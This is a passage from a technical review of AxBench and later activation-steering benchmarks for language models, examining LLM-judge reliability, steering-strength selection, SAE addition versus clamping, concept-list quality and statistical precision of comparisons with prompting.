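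The human raters and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order. Two random orderings of five methods would match once in 120 times, so this is unlikely to be luck. CCS came first, with a mean overall score of 1.01 from both the people and the judge. Linear-AcT came second, but its two scores differed (0.50 and 0.66), and the paper is unclear about which came from the people.

The people and the judge agreed to two decimal places on CCS but differed by 0.16 on Linear-AcT, so the gap between first and second place was 0.51 on one set of ratings and 0.35 on the other. A bias for or against one method would produce this pattern, and 0.16 is more than twice DiffMean's lead over the SAE in AxBench. But with only about 59 answers per method, the difference could also be chance.

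Agreement on individual answers depended on the rating. The table below gives two measures of agreement between people, based on the 94 answers that more than one person rated. Gwet's AC2 corrects for chance agreement and is more reliable than most such measures when nearly all ratings are the same. The last column gives the rank correlation between human and judge ratings over all 296 answers.

| Rating | Identical ratings between people | Gwet's AC2 | Correlation of judge with people |
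|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 54.8% | 0.508 | 0.548 |
| Instruct | 67.4% | 0.796 | 0.548 |
| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.780 | 0.194 |

People agreed least on the concept rating, which shows whether steering had any effect. They gave identical ratings on its three-level scale only slightly more than half the time. A better judge model can't fully solve this, because people disagree about what counts as expressing a concept such as "references to temporal states and experiences related to aging".

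The judge's fluency ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones. People gave the top rating to 228 of the 296 answers, while the judge gave a 1 to 175 of them, and the human ratings were 0.33 points higher on average. Xenos and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the judge's stricter standard and to how little the human ratings varied, rather than to disagreement about which methods are better.

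That is probably only part of the explanation. With these proportions, a judge that ranked the answers exactly as people did, but rated them more strictly, could still reach a correlation of roughly 0.5. The human fluency ratings also seem noisy. Two people who each gave the top rating to a random 77% of answers would agree more than 60% of the time, not far below the 71.1% agreement observed. The study therefore gives little support to the judge's fluency ratings of individual answers, but it doesn't show that people would rate them more consistently.

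A judge that is too strict about fluency mostly turns a 2 into a 1, which lowers the overall score by half a point if the other two ratings are 2. This reduces the scores of successful methods most, because an answer with a zero on any rating already scores zero overall. Such strictness would make the gap between prompting and the SAE look smaller than it is.

The study includes neither an SAE nor prompting, so it doesn't check the judge on the comparison that made AxBench well known. It also leaves out concepts about code, mathematics, punctuation and function words. Xenos and colleagues excluded punctuation and function words because successful steering towards them looks the same as damaged text. AxBench's concepts are often skewed towards single tokens, so the human ratings don't cover some of the hardest cases for the judge.

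### Rewording the rubric

Xenos and colleagues had to change the AxBench prompts before giving them to human raters. They replaced "sentence fragment" with "response", because the original phrase confused people reading a complete, formatted answer. They also asked raters to ignore lists, headings and bold text, which raters otherwise marked down as bad writing. The judge's prompt did not include this instruction, so formatting may explain some of the judge's strictness about fluency.

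The reworded version also clarifies that "natural" means only that the concept fits into the sentences. AxBench's original wording gives the top concept rating to text with "stronger and more natural integration", and people took this to mean that the concept should suit the question. They marked down answers that brought fishing into an unrelated topic, even though methods in AxBench are supposed to do this. AxBench's concept judge is less likely to misread the wording this way because it doesn't see the instruction, but an out-of-place concept is often obvious from the answer alone.

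Yang and colleagues say their judge prompts follow AxBench, but their concept prompt is worded differently. Under their prompt, the judge gives a 1 when the concept is "not obvious or directly demonstrated" and a 2 when it is clearly and effectively present. The judge is still instructed to point out awkward uses of the concept in its explanation, but the rating definitions no longer mention awkwardness or natural integration. If the concept is baseball, an answer that brings it in clumsily but unmistakably should get a 1 under AxBench's prompt and a 2 under theirs. If the other two ratings are 2, the answer's overall score rises from 1.5 to 2.

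The newer wording should raise scores for methods that insert concepts crudely, which probably means activation steering more than prompting. It can't do much for a method that usually fails to insert the concept, because an answer without the concept scores 0 under either version. Comparing concept scores directly between the two papers is still risky, even though both use gpt-4o-mini and a scale from 0 to 2.

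Xenos and colleagues use a quite different prompt for emotions and personality traits. The judge gives three ratings from 0 to 100 in one reply. The prompt describes several points on each scale and includes three sample texts with fluency ratings of 15, 55 and 95. Xenos and colleagues also tell the judge that expressing the emotion strongly does not count as drifting from the task. These additions address the missing examples and the confusion about out-of-place concepts. But the judge is not asked to explain its ratings, and because it gives all three together, one can influence another.

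The human study covers only the AxBench prompts, so we can't tell from it whether the newer design is better. The judge's strictness matters more with the newer design, because Xenos and colleagues count only steering settings that score above 85 on both fluency and adherence to the task. A judge that rates fluency lower than people do would exclude settings that people find readable. CCS beats prompting on emotions and personality under this system, while prompting wins on AxBench. This difference may not be due to the judge's instructions, because the concepts and the scoring rule also differ.

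### Changing the writer or the judge

Having two judges rate the same texts would directly test a judge's influence. The comparisons available here also change other parts of the experiment, but they still help test whether gpt-4o-mini favours its own style.

In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the training examples and the steering prompts, and gpt-4o-mini only judges. If the other methods beat the SAE because the judge recognised its own writing, their advantage should shrink in this setup. Instead, it grew for all three methods in the table below, at layer 20 of both models.

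| Lead over the SAE in overall score | 2B: AxBench | 2B: Yang and colleagues | 9B: AxBench | 9B: Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.580 | 0.770 | 0.884 | 0.949 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.358 | 0.375 | 0.439 | 0.497 |
| DiffMean | 0.027 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.267 |

The two experiments also differ in their concepts, the wording of the concept prompt and how they choose steering strengths, so the increases can't be attributed to the change of writer. But the leads don't depend on gpt-4o-mini having written the training data. The judge could still have a general preference for the style of large chat models, since DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-4o-mini may write similarly.

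Prompting also scores higher than a plain difference of means under a different judge. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge, Xenos and colleagues report 1.03 for prompting and 0.48 for difference of means on Gemma-2-9B, steering at layer 21. AxBench, which used gpt-4o-mini, reports 1.075 and 0.322 for layer 20. The gap is therefore 0.55 in Xenos and colleagues' results, compared with 0.75 in AxBench. The change of judge may explain some of this difference, as may Xenos and colleagues' different steering strengths, longer limit of 300 tokens and simpler prompting instruction.

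Xenos and colleagues also report that their three test models score between 0.15 and 0.17 without steering. Going by the earlier bounds, 8% to 17% of these unsteered answers received no zero rating. Some of them probably contain the concept by coincidence, since an answer about business may well mention product development. In others, the judge may have wrongly rated the concept as present.

The plain SAE's average in AxBench, 0.165, falls within the same range. This overlap suggests that a good part of the SAE's score could come from answers that would have passed without steering. It doesn't prove that the SAE had no effect, because the judge, models and concepts differ. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the SAE did improve slightly on the unsteered model. Subtracting the same unsteered score from every method's score would leave the gaps in points unchanged but make prompting's score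 much more than five times the SAE's.

The judge's errors can also affect which features researchers choose. Jørgensen and Hansen use the concept rating alone to test whether their labels for SAE features are correct, and they adjusted the settings of their labelling method by hand to raise it. A correct label can look wrong if the judge fails to recognise a specialised topic, and a poor label can look right if the judge scores a broad one too highly. They tested their method on some forums and a model layer that they hadn't used for the adjustments. This guards against settings that only suit the original data, but not against errors the judge makes on both the original and new data, because they use the same kind of rating for both.

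## How does the choice of steering strength affect the scores?

A steering method with a good direction can still fail, because steering that is too weak leaves the answer unchanged and steering that is too strong often makes it repetitive. AxBench therefore searches for a suitable strength for each concept before scoring a steering method. Prompting and finetuning don't need this search, so a poorly chosen strength can't lower their scores.

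### How AxBench searches

For each concept and method, AxBench uses five instructions to pick one of 14 steering factors, then scores that factor on five other instructions. The strength α is the factor times the concept's largest recorded activation. Every steering direction except SSV's has length 1, so for the other methods α is also the length of the vector that AxBench adds.

For one of its extra experiments, *AxBench* lists the steering factors it searched: 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100. The highest is 250 times the lowest, and the steps between them are coarse. ReFT-r1 must have had a different list, because the sample outputs show it at factors of 0.2 and 1.0.

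Wu and colleagues took the largest activation from Neuronpedia for the SAE but measured it on the concept detection texts for the other methods. When they measured it on those texts for the SAE too, its average score fell from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. A small effect makes sense because if the estimate is 20% too high, every strength on the list is also 20% too high, and the search can compensate by picking a lower factor.

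### The cost of a wrong pick

Five answers per factor is a small sample for choosing between factors. Suppose that for some concept, answers succeed 30% of the time at one factor and 20% at another, and the benchmark samples five answers at each. The better factor gets more successes in 50% of cases, the worse one gets more in 23%, and they tie in 27%. If the benchmark breaks ties at random, it picks the worse factor about 36% of the time.

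The winning factor averages 1.8 successes in its five trials, an apparent success rate of 36%. This is higher than the true rate of either factor because a lucky run helps a factor win. Scoring the winner on new instructions removes this bias and gives 26% on average, which is the true success rate of a factor chosen this way.

But 26% is below the 30% that the better factor would have achieved. Held-out scoring measures the chosen factor fairly but doesn't improve the choice. In this example, wrong choices lower the steering method's score by about an eighth, a loss that prompting avoids.

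Even with 20 trials per factor, the benchmark would still pick the worse factor about 23% of the time. Reducing this error rate to 5% would take roughly 100 trials per factor. For 14 factors and 500 concepts, that would require 700,000 texts per method at each site, compared with 35,000 now, and the judge has to rate each text three times.

The problem is worse for methods that rarely succeed. The plain SAE succeeds on only about 8% to 17% of its answers. If a factor succeeds 12% of the time, all five trials fail in 53% of cases, and the factor looks no better than one that has no effect. For many concepts, the factor chosen for the SAE may depend mostly on luck and on how the code breaks ties.

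Even so, this noise can't explain why the SAE scores below prompting. If better selection doubled the SAE's score to 0.33, it would still be well below ReFT-r1 (0.543) and prompting (0.894). The ranking of the steering methods is also fairly reliable, since all of them go through the same search, but a method that works over a wide range of strengths loses less from a poorly chosen strength than one that works only in a narrow range.

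### Adding or clamping

The strength also depends on what the benchmark does with it. AxBench adds the SAE feature's direction, but Anthropic's researchers usually clamp the feature instead, which means setting its activation to a fixed value. If *h* is the model's activation, *z* the feature's natural activation and *d* its decoder direction, the two operations are:

- addition: *h* + α*d*
- clamping: *h* + (α − *z*)*d*

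Clamping has this simple formula because the procedure adds the SAE's reconstruction error back in, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The two operations are identical when the feature is inactive, because *z* is then 0, but clamping adds less when the feature is already active.

*AxBench* tests both, along with a "minimum" version of clamping that changes the activation only if it is below the target. The table gives the overall scores.

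| SAE steering | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Addition, other estimate of largest activation | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.163 | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| Minimum clamping | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |

Compared with addition, clamping roughly halves the SAE's average score, which would put the SAE below LAT, PCA and the linear probe, and above only SSV. The main results use addition, the better method for the SAE. The difference is smaller on the larger model, and at layer 31 the two methods are nearly even, with clamping's win rate at 49.2% across concepts.

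Clamping's poor performance is surprising, because SAE features are inactive on most tokens, where the two operations should agree. One possible reason is that the formula printed in *AxBench* calculates *z* from the encoder matrix alone, without the offset and threshold that set most activations to zero. If the code does the same, clamping changes the activation at nearly every token, even at a strength of zero. This would also explain why weak clamping affected the model in much the same way as strong clamping, a result that Wu and colleagues call odd.

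Clamping can work on these models. Jørgensen and Hansen apply the threshold before clamping, and their SAE scores on Gemma-2-9B come close to LoRA's, although they also use different features and a finer search for the steering strength.

### A test with the Eiffel Tower

In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a model steered with an SAE to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The demo is hard to reconcile with the low scores of SAEs in AxBench. A later experiment tested whether the effect could be reproduced on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Eiffel Tower as the concept.

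The design differs from AxBench in several ways. It covers one concept, the Eiffel Tower, and the experimenters chose the feature by hand after checking that the texts that activate it most are clearly about the tower. They used half of about 800 Alpaca-Eval instructions for tuning and the other half for the final test. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rated the answers using rubrics similar to AxBench's.

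The first sweep tested a range of strengths on 50 instructions each, ten times as many as AxBench uses per strength. The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer, or about twice the feature's largest recorded activation of 4.77. Weaker steering had no visible effect, and much stronger steering produced strings such as "E E E E". Even with the larger sample, the curve of overall scores was very noisy.

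The range of strengths that worked was narrow and depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11, so neither strength worked for both prompts. AxBench has the same limitation because it uses one strength per concept for all five test instructions.

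The 14 factors listed above would fit this feature poorly. Around the best strength, they would give only 7.6, 9.5 and 14.3. Seven of the 14 would give strengths above 20, where this model almost always produced gibberish. Gemma's features may behave differently, but factors spaced this widely can easily miss a narrow peak in the scores.

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings because, with the arithmetic mean, the best strength in this sweep would have been close to zero.

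On the 400 test instructions, addition at the best strength scored 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruct, 0.78 for fluency and 0.44 overall. A system prompt telling the model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response scored 1.67 overall. The SAE's overall score is much higher than its 0.165 in AxBench, but the gap to prompting is also larger, at 1.23 points instead of 0.73. This comparison is rough because the models, concepts and judges differ.

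Clamping at the same strength then raised the concept rating without lowering the other two. The experiment did not search separately for the best clamping strength, so this result is the opposite of what happened in AxBench. The experimenters suggest that clamping either prevents the feature from becoming too active after the model has already written about the concept or counteracts other features that suppress the concept. The formula for clamping fits the first explanation better, because clamping differs from addition only where the feature is already active. They tested neither explanation, and one feature in one model is weak evidence that clamping is better in general.

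They also steered eight Eiffel Tower features at once, across four layers, and tuned all eight strengths together. This improved the overall score only slightly, and prompting remained clearly better throughout.

### Decoding settings

Decoding settings determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. A temperature below 1.0 favours the most probable tokens, and a repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

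Temperature and repetition penalty matter for steering because steering too hard often causes repetition. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a temperature of 0.5 and a modest repetition penalty of 1.1 clearly improved fluency and instruction following without reducing the concept rating.

AxBench uses a temperature of 1.0 and no repetition penalty. Wu and colleagues found that decoding settings could raise or lower a method's overall score. They note that earlier steering papers often penalise repetition, and argue that this is not the fairest setting because people don't normally use language models that way. A penalty can also hide damage that a benchmark should probably count, because it suppresses repetition caused by the steering.

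On the other hand, anyone who steers a model can also easily change its decoding settings, so a repetition penalty is a reasonable part of the method if the purpose is to test how well steering can work in practice. The penalty would probably help strong activation steering more than prompting, since a prompted model rarely gets stuck in a loop. That would narrow the gap between the two, but nothing in the Eiffel Tower results suggests that it would close it.

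A fair test would run every method with and without the penalty and search for the best steering strength separately in each case, because a model that can't repeat itself may tolerate stronger steering. Scores are also hard to compare between papers that use different settings. For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a temperature of 0.6, excludes the least probable tokens, and allows 1,024 tokens per answer instead of 128.

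### Strength during training

SSV, the supervised steering vector, finished last in AxBench with an average score of 0.026. Later results suggest that this was largely due to the strength used in training, where AxBench fixed the steering factor at 1. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two alternatives. One varies the factor at random during training and then selects a factor for each concept, as AxBench does. The other learns the factor together with the direction, so no factor has to be selected afterwards.

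| How training treats the factor | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 (SSV) | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
| Random, then selected per concept | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Learned with the direction | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |

All three rows use the same basic training objective. With random factors, the method goes from last place to above ReFT-r1, which scored 0.633 and 0.630 at the two Gemma sites. The rise from 0.024 to 0.788 is far too large to be selection noise, though other training details may account for part of it because the Gemma figures in the first two rows come from earlier papers.

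Comparing learned factors with factors selected per concept also gives a rough idea of how much selection lowers a strong method's scores. In the table, scores are 0.03 to 0.12 higher with learned factors. With a different objective, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, the scores changed by only +0.013, −0.006 and +0.035. Training the factor and direction together also changes the direction, so these figures don't isolate the effect of selecting the wrong factor, but they suggest that this effect is small for methods that succeed often.

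Bao and colleagues still have to search for good learning rates and starting values, but only once per layer instead of once per concept. Their approach has to be trained on labelled examples, so it doesn't help with the plain SAE or DiffMean, which get their directions in other ways and still need someone to choose a strength.

### Selection rules in later papers

Some later work keeps the AxBench rule. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang et al., 2025), a study of 90 sparse autoencoders, chooses the steering strength on one set of instructions and computes the score on five other instructions.

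Other papers report the best score that any strength achieved, which can greatly inflate results. Suppose a direction has no effect, and each answer independently has a 10% chance of passing by coincidence. If a benchmark tries 14 strengths on five instructions each and reports the best success rate, that rate will average 36%. Testing the chosen strength on held-out instructions would give 10% on average. Reporting the best score also favours methods with more strengths to try, and it makes any comparison with prompting unfair unless the prompt gets the same number of attempts.

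*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compares an SAE with HARP, its own training-free method, at seven strengths each. It takes each method's best score across strengths for each of ten concepts, then averages those scores. Even with this selection, the SAE scored above zero on only one concept. HARP reached 0.20 on the combined score and 0.78 on concept relevance, but these numbers can come from different strengths because the paper picks the best strength separately for each measure. HARP's concept relevance kept rising at strengths of 200 and above, where fluency and instruction following collapsed.

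A rule can also be unfair because of the range of strengths it covers. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) takes the best result for each baseline on each model and task, but most of the strengths it tries come from ranges reported for one of those baselines, ODESteer. On the model Falcon-7B, for example, it tests a strength of 1 and strengths of 20 to 23, but nothing in between. Another baseline, CAA, often improved as the strength increased, so its best setting may lie outside the range. The paper concludes that the best strength depends on both the model and the method, which is a good reason not to use one method's range for another.

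Using one strength for many concepts reduces the noise. If AxBench chose a single factor per method and site, it could base the choice on 2,500 answers instead of five, and it would almost never pick a clearly worse factor. But no single factor suits every concept, so a shared one lowers the scores of methods whose best strength varies widely between concepts, even if each of their directions works well at its own best strength.

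*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses one strength per task. It tries 20 values for ordinary linear steering and 40 for a method that uses a gate to reduce the strength. Both lists have the same spacing, and the extra values extend the range upwards to make up for the gate. With a separate test set, a longer list of this kind gives little unfair advantage.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models towards or away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), fixes the steering strength before testing because choosing it on the test data would inflate the results. However, 12% to 15% of the test questions were also used in the tuning. It chooses the strength at which a vector's effect differs most from that of ten random vectors of the same strength. This guards against mistaking general disruption for steering, but it ignores damage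 to the model, so it favours methods with large effects over methods with smaller effects that do less damage.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual choice of strength as largely heuristic and proposes a rule that directly limits the loss of text quality. Researchers first find the strength at which the text clearly breaks down and discard everything above it. From the remaining strengths, they choose the one at which the text expresses the concept most while the loss of quality stays within a fixed limit. Every method is then held to the same limit, as when methods are compared at one level of quality on a trade-off curve. The choice of limit can still decide which method scores best, because a strict limit favours methods that work with weak steering, while a loose one favours methods that need stronger steering but express the concept more fully.

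## Which concepts are tested, and where do they come from?

Nearly all the scores so far are averages over a list of concepts, and in *AxBench* those concepts are labels for SAE features. In November 2024, Wu and colleagues copied the labels for Gemma Scope features from Neuronpedia, at most 16,000 per SAE, and sampled 500 for each of the four sites. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o-mini had written most of the labels. One of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B has about 131,000 features, so the copied labels cover at most about an eighth of its features.

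### From a label to a test

For each label, gpt-4o-mini classifies the concept as text, code or mathematics. It then answers instructions of that kind and includes the concept in its answers, avoiding the label's own words where possible. The supervised methods train on these answers. gpt-4o-mini also judges the steered models' answers against the same label, so the label is the benchmark's only definition of the concept.

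Sampling from a list of features also gives more weight to themes that have many features. The list for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B includes "error messages related to system calls and file operations" and "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues". It also has at least three more labels about errors in code. A person listing concepts to steer a model towards would probably include errors in code only once, if at all.

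### Labels that don't suit an ordinary answer

The steering test uses everyday requests from Alpaca-Eval, regardless of the concept. The table shows five labels that *AxBench* gives as examples and the difficulty each one creates.

| Label | Type | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "References to rental services and associated equipment" | Text | Easy to recognise, but seldom fits the question |
| "Statements about the nature and condition of entities" | Text | Almost any factual answer contains some |
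| "Statements or phrases involving the act of saying or expressing something" | Text | A passing "experts say" might count |
| "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts" | Math | Could mean square roots, solutions of equations or the word itself |
| "C/C++ programming syntax elements" (shortened) | Code | Code in an answer about schools makes it less relevant and less fluent |

The rental label is a reasonable test. A model explaining why some families choose private schools can mention hiring a marquee, and a judge can check whether it did. The label about entities is a poor test because an unsteered answer may already satisfy it. Labels like this raise every method's score and shrink the gaps between methods. They may also partly explain why unsteered answers sometimes score above zero.

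The benchmark's data pipeline uses gpt-4o-mini to find related words for building difficult negative examples, with instructions to return nothing if a concept is too broad or vague. But these examples are used only for concept detection, and the steering test keeps all 500 labels.

Labels about punctuation or function words are harder still to judge, which is why Xenos and colleagues left them out of their human study.

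### Does the list help or hurt SAEs?

The list favours SAEs in one respect, because every concept on it comes from a feature that the SAE has, whereas a user's own concept might have no matching feature. If only 60% of the concepts users wanted had a usable feature, the SAE's average score across all of them would be about 60% of its usual score, plus whatever unsteered answers score by chance on the other 40%. Supervised methods' scores would not drop, since these methods can learn a direction for any concept with examples.

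Taking concepts from SAE feature labels puts SAEs at a disadvantage when a label is wrong. Suppose a feature responds to the word "root" in any context, but its label mentions only mathematics. The SAE then steers with a direction for "root", while the judge checks for mathematics. The wrong label lowers only the SAE's score, because the other methods don't use the feature. ReFT-r1 and DiffMean learn from texts written to match the label, and prompting uses the label directly.

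To estimate how many labels would have to be wrong to explain the SAE's lower average, assume that it scores *s* when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. If a share *w* of labels is wrong, the SAE's average is (1 − *w*)*s*. For the SAE to match DiffMean's 0.239 on correctly labelled concepts and still average 0.165, 31% of the labels would have to be wrong. Matching ReFT-r1 would take 70%, and matching prompting 82%. These are minimums, because an answer can score above zero by coincidence even when the label is wrong.

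Bad labels could account for DiffMean's whole lead, since an error rate of 31% is plausible for short descriptions written by fairly weak models. An error rate of 82% is much less plausible. Testing this explanation properly requires relabelling the features or choosing different ones, which the next section covers.

### Code and mathematics

About a third of the concepts are not ordinary text.

| Site | Text | Code | Math |
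|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 66.4% | 24.4% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 71.6% | 21.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 66.8% | 25.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 63.4% | 28.2% | 8.4% |

*AxBench* doesn't break down its steering scores by concept type, but its overall averages still show that prompting beats the SAE on text concepts. The SAE's average on text concepts is at most about 0.25 (0.165/0.67), assuming it scored zero on every code and math concept. Prompting's is at least about 0.35, assuming it scored a perfect 2 on every code and math concept. The same calculation can't show whether DiffMean or the SAE scores higher on text concepts.

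The type of concept also affects what DiffMean learns. For a code concept, all the positive training examples are responses to coding instructions, but only about 15% of the negative examples are. The difference between the two groups' means is therefore a direction that partly represents the concept and partly represents code in general.

An experiment by Xenos and colleagues suggests that this kind of imbalance can lower scores substantially. They built two training sets of equal size for ten AxBench concepts. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. They tested a direction computed as the concept's mean minus the average of all the concepts' means. With the skewed set, the score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the direction pointed mostly towards the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85). Removing the topic component raised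 the score to 0.583.

The experiment shows that a difference of means can score low because of the examples chosen for the concept, even if the model represents the concept well. It did not test the split between code and text, and pushing a model towards code may even help it express a code concept.

In later tests of transfer to other languages, Yang and colleagues use only text concepts because they don't consider changing the prompt's language a meaningful test for code or math.

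### How precise is an average over 500 concepts?

*AxBench* reports average scores without confidence intervals, but the scoring scale limits how wide those intervals can be. If scores lie between 0 and 2 and average *m*, their standard deviation across concepts is at most √(*m*(2 − *m*)). The table uses this limit to calculate the widest possible 95% margins of error.

| Method | Average score | Concepts over all sites | Widest margin |
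|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 2,000 | ±0.044 |
| SFT | 0.676 | 40 | ±0.29 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 2,000 | ±0.039 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 2,000 | ±0.028 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 2,000 | ±0.024 |

Sampling different concepts from the same list would not change the order of prompting, ReFT-r1, DiffMean and the SAE. The rank of full finetuning is much less certain. Its average lies between LoReFT's 0.741 and LoRA's 0.615, but with only 40 concepts, its true rank could be above or below both.

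Results for single sites are also less certain. DiffMean leads the SAE by 0.027 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and by 0.018 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, but the margin of error on each difference could be as large as about 0.07 if the two methods' errors are independent. DiffMean's win rate at layer 31 is 52.2%, which is compatible with no difference between the methods. The margin of error on a win rate over 500 concepts is at most 4.4 points, and it would still be about 2.8 points if 60% of the comparisons were ties. DiffMean's advantage is clear only at the two earlier sites, where it leads by 0.12 and 0.13.

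Testing more answers per concept can't replace testing more concepts. With *K* concepts and *n* answers for each, the variance of the average score is

σ²(concepts)/*K* + σ²(answers)/(*Kn*)

where the first σ² is the variance of the true scores between concepts and the second is the variance between answers for the same concept. Increasing *n* reduces only the second term. The comparison by Yang and colleagues that showed the effect of the arithmetic mean used 50 concepts with 20 instructions each. Its error from the choice of concepts is about 3.2 times as large as with 500 concepts, however many instructions it uses.

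An interval calculated from the spread of concept scores includes some of the noise from writing and judging, because random errors in individual answers also increase that spread. It does not include errors that affect all the concepts, such as a judge that is too strict about fluency or a flaw in how gpt-4o-mini writes the training texts.

The interval also applies only to other samples from Neuronpedia's list, so it can't predict scores on a list of behaviours that someone wants to control.

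### Testing each method on its own concepts

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) object that AxBench assumes one fixed list of concepts, while unsupervised methods generally find different features from one another. They instead score each unsupervised method on the concepts it found itself, and score DiffMean on both sets.

Their own method is semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). It works on the neurons of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They record the neuron activations for many tokens in a matrix *A* and approximate it as *A* ≈ *ZY*. Each column of *Z* is a feature, defined as a weighted group of neurons, and SNMF keeps only the largest 1% of the weights. The entries of *Y* can't be negative and give each feature's contribution to each token's activations, so researchers can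 label a feature by looking up the tokens it came from.

For steering, they compare 100 SNMF features per layer with 100 randomly chosen features from public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also train small SAEs with 100 features on the same data as SNMF. GPT-4o-mini describes every feature, and each feature is tested on whether it steers the model towards its own description. For DiffMean, GPT-4o-mini takes each description and writes 72 sentences with the concept and 72 without it.

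Shafran and colleagues steer the model at seven strengths in both directions and generate eight continuations of "I think that" for each of the 14 combinations. They match the strengths by how much the steering changes the model's output probabilities. The score is the harmonic mean of the concept and fluency ratings. They leave out the instruct rating because these models aren't trained to follow instructions. They report the best combination's score without testing that combination on new texts, which inflates the scores.

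SNMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested and often matched or beat DiffMean. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.10, 0.27, 0.31, 0.45 and 0.31 at layers 0, 8, 16, 23 and 31. The scores for DiffMean and the SAEs appear only in a chart, so the exact gaps are unknown. SNMF's standard deviations range from 0.12 to 0.32, and with 100 features the margins are roughly ±0.02 to ±0.06. These standard deviations are less than half the theoretical limit used in the table above, so the margins for AxBench may be considerably narrower than the ones shown there.

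This design doesn't penalise an unsupervised method for lacking a feature that another method found. But SNMF and the SAEs are tested on different concepts, and one set may be easier. SNMF learned its features from only 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote on 20 concepts. One of these features represents the word "resonate", which is probably easier to steer towards than many features from an SAE trained on far more varied text.

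DiffMean's scores on the two sets help correct for this. Suppose SNMF scores 0.45 and DiffMean 0.40 on the SNMF concepts, while the SAE scores 0.25 and DiffMean 0.30 on the SAE concepts. SNMF leads the SAE by 0.20, but DiffMean also scores 0.10 higher on the SNMF concepts, so about half of SNMF's lead would be due to easier concepts. This correction assumes that an easier set helps all methods equally.

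The comparison includes no prompting, so even a perfect correction would provide little evidence about AxBench's main result. The comparison does show that an unsupervised method can compete with DiffMean when tested on concepts it has features for. The public SAEs had the same advantage and still scored lower than SNMF. However, the descriptions differ from Neuronpedia's in the later layers, where GPT-4o-mini bases them on the words a feature makes more or less likely.

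### New concepts and concepts chosen by people

*AxBench* includes one test on concepts that a method had not seen in training. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 directions for about 16,000 labels, then finetuned a language model to predict the direction from the label alone. They tested this model on the usual 500 concepts, which they had left out of the training data.

| Steering score at layer 20 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
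|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, trained on each concept | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| ReFT-r1, direction predicted from the label | 0.415 | 0.466 |
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The predicted directions lose 18% and 26% of the score but still beat DiffMean and the SAE, even though they use no examples of the new concept. However, the new concepts come from the same Neuronpedia lists as the training labels, so they share the same style and flaws. Wu and colleagues found that predictions worked better in English. When they tried the Chinese title of the *Tao Te Ching*, the predicted direction favoured words such as "ethical" and "moral". The first two characters of the title together mean "morality" in modern Chinese, so the model seems to have read the title literally.

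Xenos and colleagues tested two sets of concepts chosen by people, the Big Five personality traits and a set of basic emotions, as well as AxBench concepts. The table compares prompting with CAA, a plain difference of means. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Model | AxBench: prompting / CAA | Personality: prompting / CAA | Emotion: prompting / CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
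| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 / 0.31 | 75.2 / 75.2 | 74.3 / 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.05 / 0.41 | 85.8 / 77.2 | 66.3 / 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.03 / 0.48 | 70.4 / 77.2 | 76.7 / 78.9 |

Prompting scores more than twice as high as CAA on AxBench for all three models. On personality and emotion, their scores are much closer, and CAA scores higher on Gemma-2-9B. One plausible reason is that a mood or personality can show in any answer, while an AxBench concept such as rental equipment doesn't fit naturally into most answers. But the scoring rules also differ, and unsteered models already score 61 to 68 on personality, which leaves less room for a gap.

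Prompting's large lead over a difference of means therefore doesn't hold for every set of concepts and scoring rule. It is less clear whether this is also true of its lead over SAEs, because this study didn't test an SAE. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, which used a hand-picked concept and feature, prompting still clearly beat the SAE.

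## Were sparse autoencoders tested with the right features?

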